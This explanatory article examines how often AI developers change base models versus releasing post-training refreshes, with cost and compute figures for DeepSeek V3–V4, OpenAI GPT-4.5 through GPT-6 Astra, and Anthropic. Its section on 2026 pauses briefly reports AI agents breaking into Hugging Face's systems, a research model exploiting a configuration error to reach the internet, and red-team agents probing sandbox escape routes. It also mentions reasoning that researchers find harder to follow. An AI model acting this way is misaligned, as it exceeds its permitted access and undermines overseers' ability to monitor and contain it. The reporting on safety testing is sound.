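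The expense can also keep a company from releasing a finished model. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 and then dropped the date from its website. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had trained the model successfully but used it to produce training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lee found the economics plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it would have little reason to sell the larger model if most of the ability could move to the smaller one.

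Anthropic's Dario Amodei contradicted part of this story, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more ..." (quoted by Epoch AI). His denial may cover only the first version of that model, and it leaves open whether Anthropic trained an Opus. If Anthropic did, the gap between its large base models was shorter than the public record suggests.

### Had pretraining stopped paying?

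Some observers explained the long intervals more simply, by arguing that larger base models were no longer much better. Lee collected the evidence in December 2024. Bloomberg had reported that Google's next model was falling short of internal expectations and that Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. The Information had reported that Orion, OpenAI's internal name for GPT-4.5, improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

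Lee argued that the cost of serving these models could not be the whole reason for holding them back. OpenAI had just started selling a $200-a-month subscription, so it clearly believed that some customers would pay for a dramatically better model. Two months later, it released Orion as GPT-4.5, first to those subscribers and to developers. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours, according to Fortune.

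OpenAI's own scores, in per cent, show why the reception was cool. The last column is o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its high setting.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
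| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a wide margin on some, but it scored lower than a much cheaper model on mathematics, science and one of the two programming tests. Programming mattered most commercially. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the popular name for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and regarded this as "a big disaster".

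Chen replied that nothing had tailed off. He said that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4.5's performance from its earlier models and that the model had matched the prediction. OpenAI has not published that prediction, so outsiders have to take his word for it or make their own.

Chow and Gross-Whitaker (2025) did the latter in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. One of their methods compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 in *effective compute*, which is the actual compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. They assume that efficiency improves fourfold each year, or 16-fold over two years. With ten times the actual compute, the total increase is 160-fold. Most people in 2025 saw a smaller step because they compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, which already included more than a year of those efficiency gains.

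Chen's "same returns" and the critics' "diminishing returns" can also both be true. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of its training compute, the same relationship that OpenAI's charts show for reasoning. Under that relationship, each tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement, as Chen said, but costs ten times as much as the one before, as the critics complained.

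By early 2025, reasoning training could improve a model for much less money than a larger pretraining run. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, it reduced the pretraining needed for the same performance tenfold, so $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. Even a much smaller saving would have been a strong incentive, which helps to explain GPT-5's smaller training budget.

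The evidence suggests that pretraining still improved models but had become a less effective use of compute than reasoning. McGrew reached the same conclusion in posts that Axios quoted. He wrote that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025 because o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. He expected this to last only until the easy gains in reasoning had run out.

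## DeepSeek V3 to V4, a model line with published training costs

DeepSeek has published chip-hours for both pretraining and reasoning training, while outsiders comparing the two stages at OpenAI have to rely on leaks and estimates. DeepSeek also names the base model behind most of its releases, so readers can usually tell whether a release is a new base model or an update built on an existing one.

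### The release sequence

| Model | Released | Type | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | New base | Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| R1 | January 2025 | Refresh | Reasoning training on V3's base |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Refresh | Further post-training |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Refresh | Further post-training |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Continued pretraining | One model that can answer with or without reasoning |
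| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | Refresh | Fixes for problems that users had reported |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Continued pretraining | Cheaper processing of long texts |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Probably a refresh | Much more reinforcement learning |
| V4 (preview) | 24 April 2026 | New base | Two new models, Pro and Flash |
| V4-Flash-0731 | July 2026 | Probably a refresh | Updated Flash |
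| V4-Pro-0813 | August 2026 | Probably a refresh | General release of Pro |

The exact dates come from DeepSeek's change log (2025) and its *Transparency* page, which lists the company's models. *DeepSeek V3.1 Release* describes the March and May versions as small updates. Willison (2026) recorded the two summer releases of V4 in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*.

Every model between V3 and V4 used V3's design, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. But DeepSeek extended the pretraining twice. eWeek's *DeepSeek V3.1 Outperforms Popular R1 in Benchmarks* reports that V3.1's base model was trained on another 840 billion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives about 946 billion for the next extension. Each is roughly 6% of V3's original pretraining data, too little to count as a new base. V3.2 has the same architecture as V3.2-Exp and probably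 the same base. For V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists one set of pretraining data for the preview and the general release, which suggests that the general release is a refresh of the preview.

DeepSeek released seven updates in the year after V3, about one every seven weeks, and took 16 months to release its next new base model. Jason Wei described the same pattern at OpenAI, but it has not always held at DeepSeek, which released two new base models, V2 and V3, in 2024.

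Some of the short intervals also mean less than they seem to. R1 followed V3 by only a month, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that V3's post-training used solutions written by a model from the R1 series, so DeepSeek must have had an early R1 before it released V3. V3.2-Exp came a week after V3.1-Terminus and performed about as well. DeepSeek released it to test a way of handling long texts with less computation.

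### What the two stages cost

V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means its weights are arranged in many separate blocks called experts. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training compute depends on the smaller number.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made for export to China. The figures for R1 come from the later, peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*. That paper and the V3 paper both assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

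| Stage | H800-hours | Chips | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | 2,048 | 54 | $5.33 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 2,048 | 2.4 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | 2,048 | 0.1 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 512 | 8.3 | $202,000 |
| R1, preparing examples | 5,000 | – | – | $10,000 |
| R1, training | 41,000 | 512 | 3.3 | $82,000 |

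(The days for V3's two shorter stages assume that DeepSeek used the whole cluster for them.)

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model behind its large gain on the AIME, with reinforcement learning alone. The model's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, so DeepSeek trained R1 separately, alternating fine-tuning on readable examples with reinforcement learning.

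The R1 work took 147,000 chip-hours in total, or 5.5% of V3's pretraining. Its two training runs lasted less than 12 days and used a quarter as many chips as V3, which took almost two months.

Training time still explains little of the interval between releases. R1-0528 came four months after R1, about ten times as long as R1's training took. Development presumably accounts for most of the difference, and both sets of figures leave it out. DeepSeek tried its method on a smaller model with older chips before it trained R1, and the V3 report excludes "prior research and ablation experiments" from its figures (an ablation removes one part of a method to see whether it matters).

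If development took the same shares of DeepSeek's chip-hours as of Olmo 3's (68.5% for pretraining and 91% for post-training), V3's pretraining would have taken 8.5 million chip-hours in total and R1's training 1.6 million. R1's total would then be 19% of the total for V3's pretraining, instead of 5.5%. DeepSeek may have worked quite differently from the Olmo team, but the example shows how counting only the final run can understate the compute used for reasoning training.

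### Why the earlier estimate was too high

Before these figures were available, Epoch AI estimated R1's compute at 6 × 10²³ FLOP (20% of V3's pretraining compute) and its cost at about $1 million. The published cost is less than a third of the estimated cost.

Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens. Epoch AI assumed that the model wrote about 2 trillion of them during training. DeepSeek has since given the number of training steps and the maximum length of a solution, which was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and twice that for the remaining 2,200. With 512 solutions per step, R1-Zero could have written at most:

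8,200 × 512 × 32,768 + 2,200 × 512 × 65,536 ≈ 211 billion tokens

This is about a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, even though it assumes that every solution reached the limit, and not all did. Training R1 used less than half as many chip-hours as training R1-Zero, so it can't account for the difference.

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active weight, and training on it takes 6. With 37 billion active weights, 2 trillion tokens therefore require 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. For 211 billion tokens, the total is 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 2% of V3's pretraining compute.

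R1-Zero nevertheless took 3.8% of V3's pretraining chip-hours, so each chip must have done at most half as much useful arithmetic per hour as in pretraining. As with Olmo 3, the chips probably spent much of their time waiting for solutions. Epoch AI did not allow for this inefficiency, so it overestimated the arithmetic by more than it overestimated the cost.

The correction changes two earlier calculations. A tenfold increase in reasoning training on R1's scale would multiply total chip time by about 1.5, rather than the 2.5 calculated from the 20% estimate. If o1 took as much chip time to train as R1, a step ten times larger would have occupied 10,000 H100s for about six days instead of 23. Both changes strengthen the argument that OpenAI could move from o1 to o3 without waiting for new hardware.

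### Smaller shares at Nvidia and Microsoft

Reasoning training for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took even less compute relative to pretraining. Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and used 140,000 H100-hours for reinforcement learning. That is close to R1's total, but under 1% of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B.

The share is so low mainly because Llama took so much compute to pretrain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3. A low percentage can therefore mean that the reasoning stage used little compute or that the base model used a lot, and readers need the absolute figures to tell which.

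Phi-4-reasoning's reasoning stage was small. Over 90 training steps, each with 64 problems and eight solutions per problem, the model generated about 46,000 solutions, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Epoch AI assumed an average of 10,000 tokens per solution, so Phi-4-reasoning's solutions came to 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion weights, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is why the stage's share is less than 0.01%.

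However, both models were first trained on solutions from other reasoning models, and their costs don't include training those other models. These figures show how cheaply a company can copy an existing ability, but are little help in estimating what it costs to make reasoning models more capable.

### How post-training grew by V3.2

V3's first post-training took 0.2% as many chip-hours as its pretraining. For R1, the figure was 5.5%. By December 2025, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the post-training budget had passed 10% of the pretraining cost. If that refers to V3's original pretraining, it means at least 266,000 chip-hours, or five and a half days on the V3 cluster. The share had therefore grown at least 1.8-fold in the little over ten months since R1. OpenAI's increase from o1 to o3 was much steeper.

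DeepSeek used some of the extra compute to train specialist copies of the base model in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. These specialists then generated training examples for a single general model. That model was slightly weaker than the specialists in their own subjects until another round of reinforcement learning eliminated the difference.

It also needed many more problems. The team collected about 85,000 tasks that require a model to use tools, such as repairing real software or searching the web. An earlier version of the model wrote some of these tasks, along with programs to check the answers. One example is planning a three-day trip within limits on hotel, restaurant and ticket prices, where a valid plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept these machine-written tasks only if the model solved them at least once in 100 attempts.

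The work improved the models' programming. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported scores of 44.6% for R1-0528, 66.0% for V3.1 and 73.1% for V3.2, which were released within about six months and all built on V3's design. DeepSeek also continued pretraining twice in that period, but it credited post-training for V3.1's better tool use, and the extra pretraining for V3.2-Exp left performance about the same. V3.2 was roughly level with GPT-5 on reasoning tests. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3.2 had used less total training compute than the leading models.

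### What changed in V4's pretraining

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion weights per token and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active weight per token, pretraining Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3, and pretraining Flash took about three quarters as much as V3.

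*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the base models before any post-training, so the scores reflect only pretraining. The scores are DeepSeek's own and are given as percentages.

| Test | V3.2 base | V4-Flash base | V4-Pro base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| LongBench-V2 (long texts) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
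| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Pro roughly doubled V3.2's scores on the two tests of factual knowledge. It improved only slightly in mathematics, and it scored higher on one programming test and lower on the other. GPT-4.5 had shown a similar pattern compared with o3-mini. A year of updates had improved DeepSeek's models most in areas with checkable answers, and the new base model improved the areas that had lagged.

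DeepSeek also redesigned the part of the model that processes earlier text. The usual design compares each new token with every previous one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. V4 compresses the earlier text first. At a length of one million tokens, Pro uses 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for the earlier text. Long solutions therefore take less computation and memory to generate, both for users and in later rounds of reasoning training.

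A larger base model does not have to be expensive for users either. TechNode reports that V4-Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $150 for GPT-4.5. V4-Pro's small number of active weights probably explains some of the difference.

### Sixteen months between base models

Computing time alone probably does not explain the gap between V3 and V4. If DeepSeek had still had only its 2,048 H800s, running as efficiently as before, V4-Pro would have taken about 160 days to train and V4-Flash another 41, for a total of less than seven months. This estimate is rough because the new design may have run more slowly and trial runs also needed chips.

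V4's new design is one documented reason for the remaining time. It combined several changes that V3 had not used, including a different algorithm for adjusting the weights. DeepSeek publicly tested one change in an earlier refresh, V3.2-Exp, which introduced a method for looking back at only the most relevant parts of a text. V4 builds on that method.

V4 was also harder to train than V3, whose pretraining DeepSeek had completed without returning to an earlier saved copy. V4's error rate jumped repeatedly, and going back to a saved copy helped only until the next jump. The team traced the problem to extreme values inside the experts, made worse by the mechanism that assigns tokens to them. It limited those values and, after each jump, temporarily assigned tokens using slightly older weights. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the second fix added about 20% to running time while active but a negligible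 amount overall. It does not say how long the team took to find that fix.

A shortage of chips is another plausible cause. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But he said this well before V4 and did not link it to any model's schedule. DeepSeek has since prepared for Chinese hardware. V3.1 used a number format suited to upcoming Chinese chips, and the V4 team tested part of its software on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. Neither fact shows that V4 was trained on Chinese chips or that changing hardware delayed it.

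### How far the figures apply to other developers

DeepSeek reported these costs itself, and some observers doubt them. V3's figure is consistent with the model's stated size and amount of training text. Together these imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip would have performed 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about a third of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a large training run. (DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high.) Anyone can count V3's weights, because DeepSeek released them, but outsiders can't verify how many tokens DeepSeek used.

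If the figures are right, a company with a good base model can train a reasoning model close to o1's level in under two weeks, for about $300,000 in chip time. OpenAI may have spent more, because it had to develop the approach first, while DeepSeek had fewer chips and more reason to economise. DeepSeek also places V4 about three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning tests, so even its newest base model is better evidence of the cost of catching up than of leading.

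GPT-4.5 used somewhere between 30 and 180 times as much compute as V3, so DeepSeek's pretraining time of 54 days on 2,048 chips can't be used to estimate how long OpenAI must wait for a data centre. DeepSeek's example does show that a developer can keep one base model competitive for a year through post-training and small amounts of extra pretraining. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI did the same after GPT-5, because OpenAI has not published comparable details about its base models.

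## GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and how often the base model changed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It released six other flagship models in the 392 days between those dates, so a new one appeared every eight weeks on average. If each had used a new base model, OpenAI would have cut the interval between bases from about two years to two months. If most were refreshes of an existing base, roughly like DeepSeek's updates to V3, OpenAI changed its base model much less often than it released a new flagship.

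| Model | Released | Months since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About June 2026 | About 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 3 |

These models did not all have the same role. GPT-5.3-Codex was mainly for programming. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest public model, but the company then gave the name Sol to a cheaper model below Astra.

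After GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released seven more models by the end of November. OpenAI dates GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna to 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November for a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later that month. Only GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the flagship, two to three months after its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Sol came a week after GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI must have been working on both at once.

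### Why GPT-5 had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's explanation starts with the lower cost of improving a model through post-training. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Its illustrative budget for GPT-4.5 was $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling pretraining would therefore cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million.

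That explains the shift to post-training, but OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. New methods need many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good practice problems, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

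OpenAI also had too few chips to spare for a much larger pretraining run. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs (the usual type of AI chip) at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size that OpenAI's old numbering implied for GPT-5, would have needed at least 200,000 of them. By one estimate, OpenAI used 44% of its compute to answer users' questions, which left about 280,000 GPUs for research and training. The run would have taken most of those, a choice Josh You called "pretty irresponsible".

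Epoch AI gave less weight to the cost of serving a large model, because OpenAI could have trained one and then used its answers to teach a smaller model that was cheaper to run. GPT-5 may not have been cheaper overall, either. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and thought that GPT-5 had probably taken more compute than GPT-4.5 once trial runs were included.

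All of this is inferred from outside estimates, but it led to a testable forecast. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep using so little compute. One estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI said the forecast might fail if good text or practice problems ran short.

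### What Astra's training run suggests

OpenAI said that Astra was built on its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Huang, who heads Nvidia, said the chips were Grace Blackwell, a newer type than the H100.

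Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the training run lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. It gives no source for the duration, and the cost follows from the duration and an assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour.

If the duration is right, each chip has two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, and utilisation is 40%, then the cluster performs 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second and the run totals between 7.8 × 10²⁶ and 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 implied 1–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But reinforcement learning leaves chips idle some of the time. If the whole run had been reinforcement learning and the chips had done half as much useful arithmetic per hour, the total would be 3.9–5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within the range for GPT-4.5.

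Epoch AI's forecast therefore looks right, and OpenAI's description of the run as its largest supports it. It is unclear whether "largest" refers to compute or to the number of chips, and how much of the run was pretraining. Josh You had expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Astra doesn't clearly contradict him, because its total compute may include a lot of reinforcement learning.

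### Which releases had a new base?

OpenAI's staff tend to avoid saying how often the base model has changed. In an interview published as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, one of the leaders of OpenAI's post-training work, was asked how long GPT-5.5 had taken and said he couldn't discuss what went into it. He did say that work on early stages such as pretraining moves in cycles of months, while work near the end of post-training can move in days.

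Dubois also described how OpenAI can improve a model without replacing its base. Separate teams work on areas such as programming, and his own team decides which of their improvements enter the final run. Perhaps half the teams have improvements ready for one release and the other half for the next. This way, a company can release a better model every month or two even if each team needs much longer.

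Without a direct statement, outsiders look for indirect signs, such as the *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which a model's training text ends. OpenAI's developer documentation gives 30 September 2024 for GPT-5 and 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers teaches a model little about recent events, so OpenAI probably trained GPT-5.2 on a lot of newer text. It could have pretrained a new base model or continued pretraining the old one, as DeepSeek did for V3.1.

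Speed is a poorer guide to the size of the base model. GPT-5.5 completed most tasks about twice as fast as its predecessor, but Dubois attributed the gain to better serving software and to a model that needed less reasoning to reach the same accuracy. A model that takes twice as long per token but writes half as many tokens finishes in the same time, so users can't infer its size from how long they wait.

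Prices can also be misleading evidence of a base model change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model from what OpenAI called its largest training run, priced at $50 per million output tokens, a third of GPT-4.5's price. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It also beat the first Astra on one test of agent tasks (long tasks that a model carries out by using software) at less than a third of the cost. The lower price alone would cut the cost by only a fifth, so the model probably used less than half as many tokens. Further post-training of the same base model could achieve that.

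#### The SemiAnalysis claim

In late 2025 SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. If so, OpenAI spent about a year and a half improving its main products without a new full-scale base model. It would also mean that GPT-5 depended even more on post-training than Epoch AI suggested.

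The claim covers only full-scale pretraining runs for broadly deployed models, so it can be true even if OpenAI pretrained several base models in that time. GPT-4.5 came from a very large pretraining run, but it hardly counts as broadly deployed because OpenAI sold it at a high price and soon withdrew it from developers. GPT-4.1 may have had a smaller new base, which would not count as full-scale. OpenAI has not confirmed the claim, and Dario Amodei has disputed part of an earlier SemiAnalysis report about his company, Anthropic. The claim also predates every model released in 2026.

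#### "Spud"

GPT-5.5 was called Spud internally before its release, and two incompatible stories circulated about its base model. According to the anonymous website Argus Report, OpenAI finished pretraining Spud on 24 March 2026 at the Texas site, on more than 100,000 H100s. That would have left about a month for post-training and testing, compared with roughly five to seven months for GPT-4.5. The reported GPU count also conflicts with Brockman's statement that Astra was the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The website also got the model's launch date wrong, so its account deserves little weight.

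A commenter on an AI forum proposed a different history, in which Spud was about the size of GPT-4.5 and might have used the same pretrained model. In this account, OpenAI lacked suitable hardware for reinforcement learning on such a large model until late 2025. The commenter relied partly on Sam Altman's remarks about training at the Texas site in March 2026, and on SemiAnalysis's claim that the work there was reinforcement learning, not pretraining.

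This version fits Epoch AI's account well. If OpenAI passed over GPT-4.5 in 2025 because post-training a large model took too much time and compute, it could have returned to that model once it had better chips. GPT-5.5 would then have a different base from GPT-5, but one pretrained before GPT-5 came out. Still, this version is a guess by someone outside OpenAI, and the company may have pretrained Spud separately.

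#### Astra

The evidence for a new base model is strongest for Astra. OpenAI credited the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (alignment means training a model to act as its developers and users intend). In a separate safety overview, OpenAI attributed some of the improvement in alignment to the mix of its pretraining data. Both statements imply that OpenAI changed the pretraining, but OpenAI didn't say in either one that it started from scratch.

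The investment site INDmoney gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, which is after GPT-5.5 was released. Astra therefore can't just be GPT-5.5's base with more reinforcement learning on problems, because it must also have been trained on newer text. But the cutoff doesn't mark the start of pretraining. OpenAI had worrying test results for Astra by 6 August, 98 days after the cutoff, so a 90-day pretraining run begun on 30 April would have left only eight days for everything else. More likely, OpenAI added recent text late in pretraining or in a separate stage afterwards.

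Press reports also suggest that the model's design changed. Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, describes a technique called "opaque recurrence" that can make Astra's reasoning harder for researchers to follow. A new design would be a good reason to pretrain again. However, in its announcement, OpenAI attributes the difficulty to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps, both of which could also result from post-training.

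The cheaper GPT-6 models are also hard to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained them "with similar methods" to Astra. They could be new base models or updates of older small ones.

This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of the interval between base models. If OpenAI introduced a new base with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Astra, the gaps from GPT-5 onwards were about four, four and five months. If only Astra had one, the gap was 13 months. The shorter gaps are technically possible, because a company with 100,000 modern chips can repeat a training run of GPT-4's size in days. The models from OpenAI's two known very large training runs, GPT-4.5 and Astra, were released 18 months apart, which is within Jason Wei's range of one to two years.

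### Sharing chips between training and users

A refresh is also easier to deploy. A large model's weights fill the memory of many chips, and engineers have to decide how to divide them and how many requests to process together. If a refresh has the same size and design as the old model, the company can load the new weights onto the same machines. A larger model needs more memory, so engineers have to make those decisions again, and the company has to find chips for it while customers are still using the old one.

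OpenAI introduced GPT-6 gradually. A limited group of organisations received Astra on 3 September, and paying users were to follow within days. Many of them could not access the model at first, and Altman apologised for a disastrous launch, Infobae reports. When GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October, paid plans used Sol and free plans used Luna, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI had good reason to serve most of them a smaller model.

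Old models also take up chips. In November, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, about half a year after its release. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it generally retires models "two generations back" to free up compute. By that usage, a generation lasts only a few months and doesn't have to involve a new base model.

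In Latent Space's August 2025 interview *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, Brockman said a developer can use additional compute for a larger model and more pretraining, for more reinforcement learning, or for letting the model work longer when it answers. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute even when people supply few problems, because the model may attempt a single task 10,000 times.

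He also pointed out that a company pays to train a model once but uses it many times. This favours keeping a base for several releases. Suppose a base costs $750 million, the middle of the range reported for Astra's run. If OpenAI replaced it after eight weeks, the training would cost about $13 million per day of use. If OpenAI kept it for a year and refreshed it, the original run would cost about $2 million per day, plus the much smaller cost of the refreshes.

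### Testing and the pauses of 2026

Shorter intervals leave less time for testing. OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer before its release in 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had been given less than a week to examine o3. A company that releases a flagship every eight weeks and tests each for six months would be testing about three at any time.

Testing lengthened the wait again for Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards before it could continue as planned, and the company slowed development and release,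 according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later, 28 days after the finding. It is unknown how much of those 28 days was delay, because the company had not published a launch date. A press report quoted in the web page *GPT 6* says OpenAI's leaders would not estimate the effect.

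OpenAI had also interrupted training. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. OpenAI held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

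Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. It said in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this difference could put the two companies on separate release schedules.

Another pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that models now practise on stored copies of web pages.

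A two-week pause takes up a quarter of an eight-week release interval but only 2% of a two-year one, so it disrupts a series of refreshes far more. Reinforcement learning is also more exposed to such incidents than pretraining, because an agent in training runs programs and may gain access to other systems before release.

The effect on releases is delayed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol during the September pause, presumably because it had already finished training them.

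GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. InfoCity reports that it was OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that the company extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for the release.

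## Claude in 2026 and what release counts measure

Anthropic released a new flagship model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half, up to 22 September. These figures come from Sullivan (2026), *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, the Arabic edition of an article for the American business magazine Fast Company. OpenAI's interval grew from 46 to 51 days over the same period. In all, Anthropic released eight flagships and OpenAI six.

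Sullivan wrote that many of the releases were repackaged and often cheaper versions of earlier flagships, and that the time between wholly new flagships had changed little at either company. So he did not conclude that Anthropic was making new models almost twice as fast. He did not define "wholly new", and Anthropic's version numbers don't show which releases had a new base model.

### Two lines of Claude models

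Until April 2026, Opus was the top tier of Anthropic's Claude range. The company then gave a few organisations access to Mythos Preview, which started a more expensive tier for the hardest work. This tier now has one model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The table leaves out Sonnet and Haiku, which are cheaper models.

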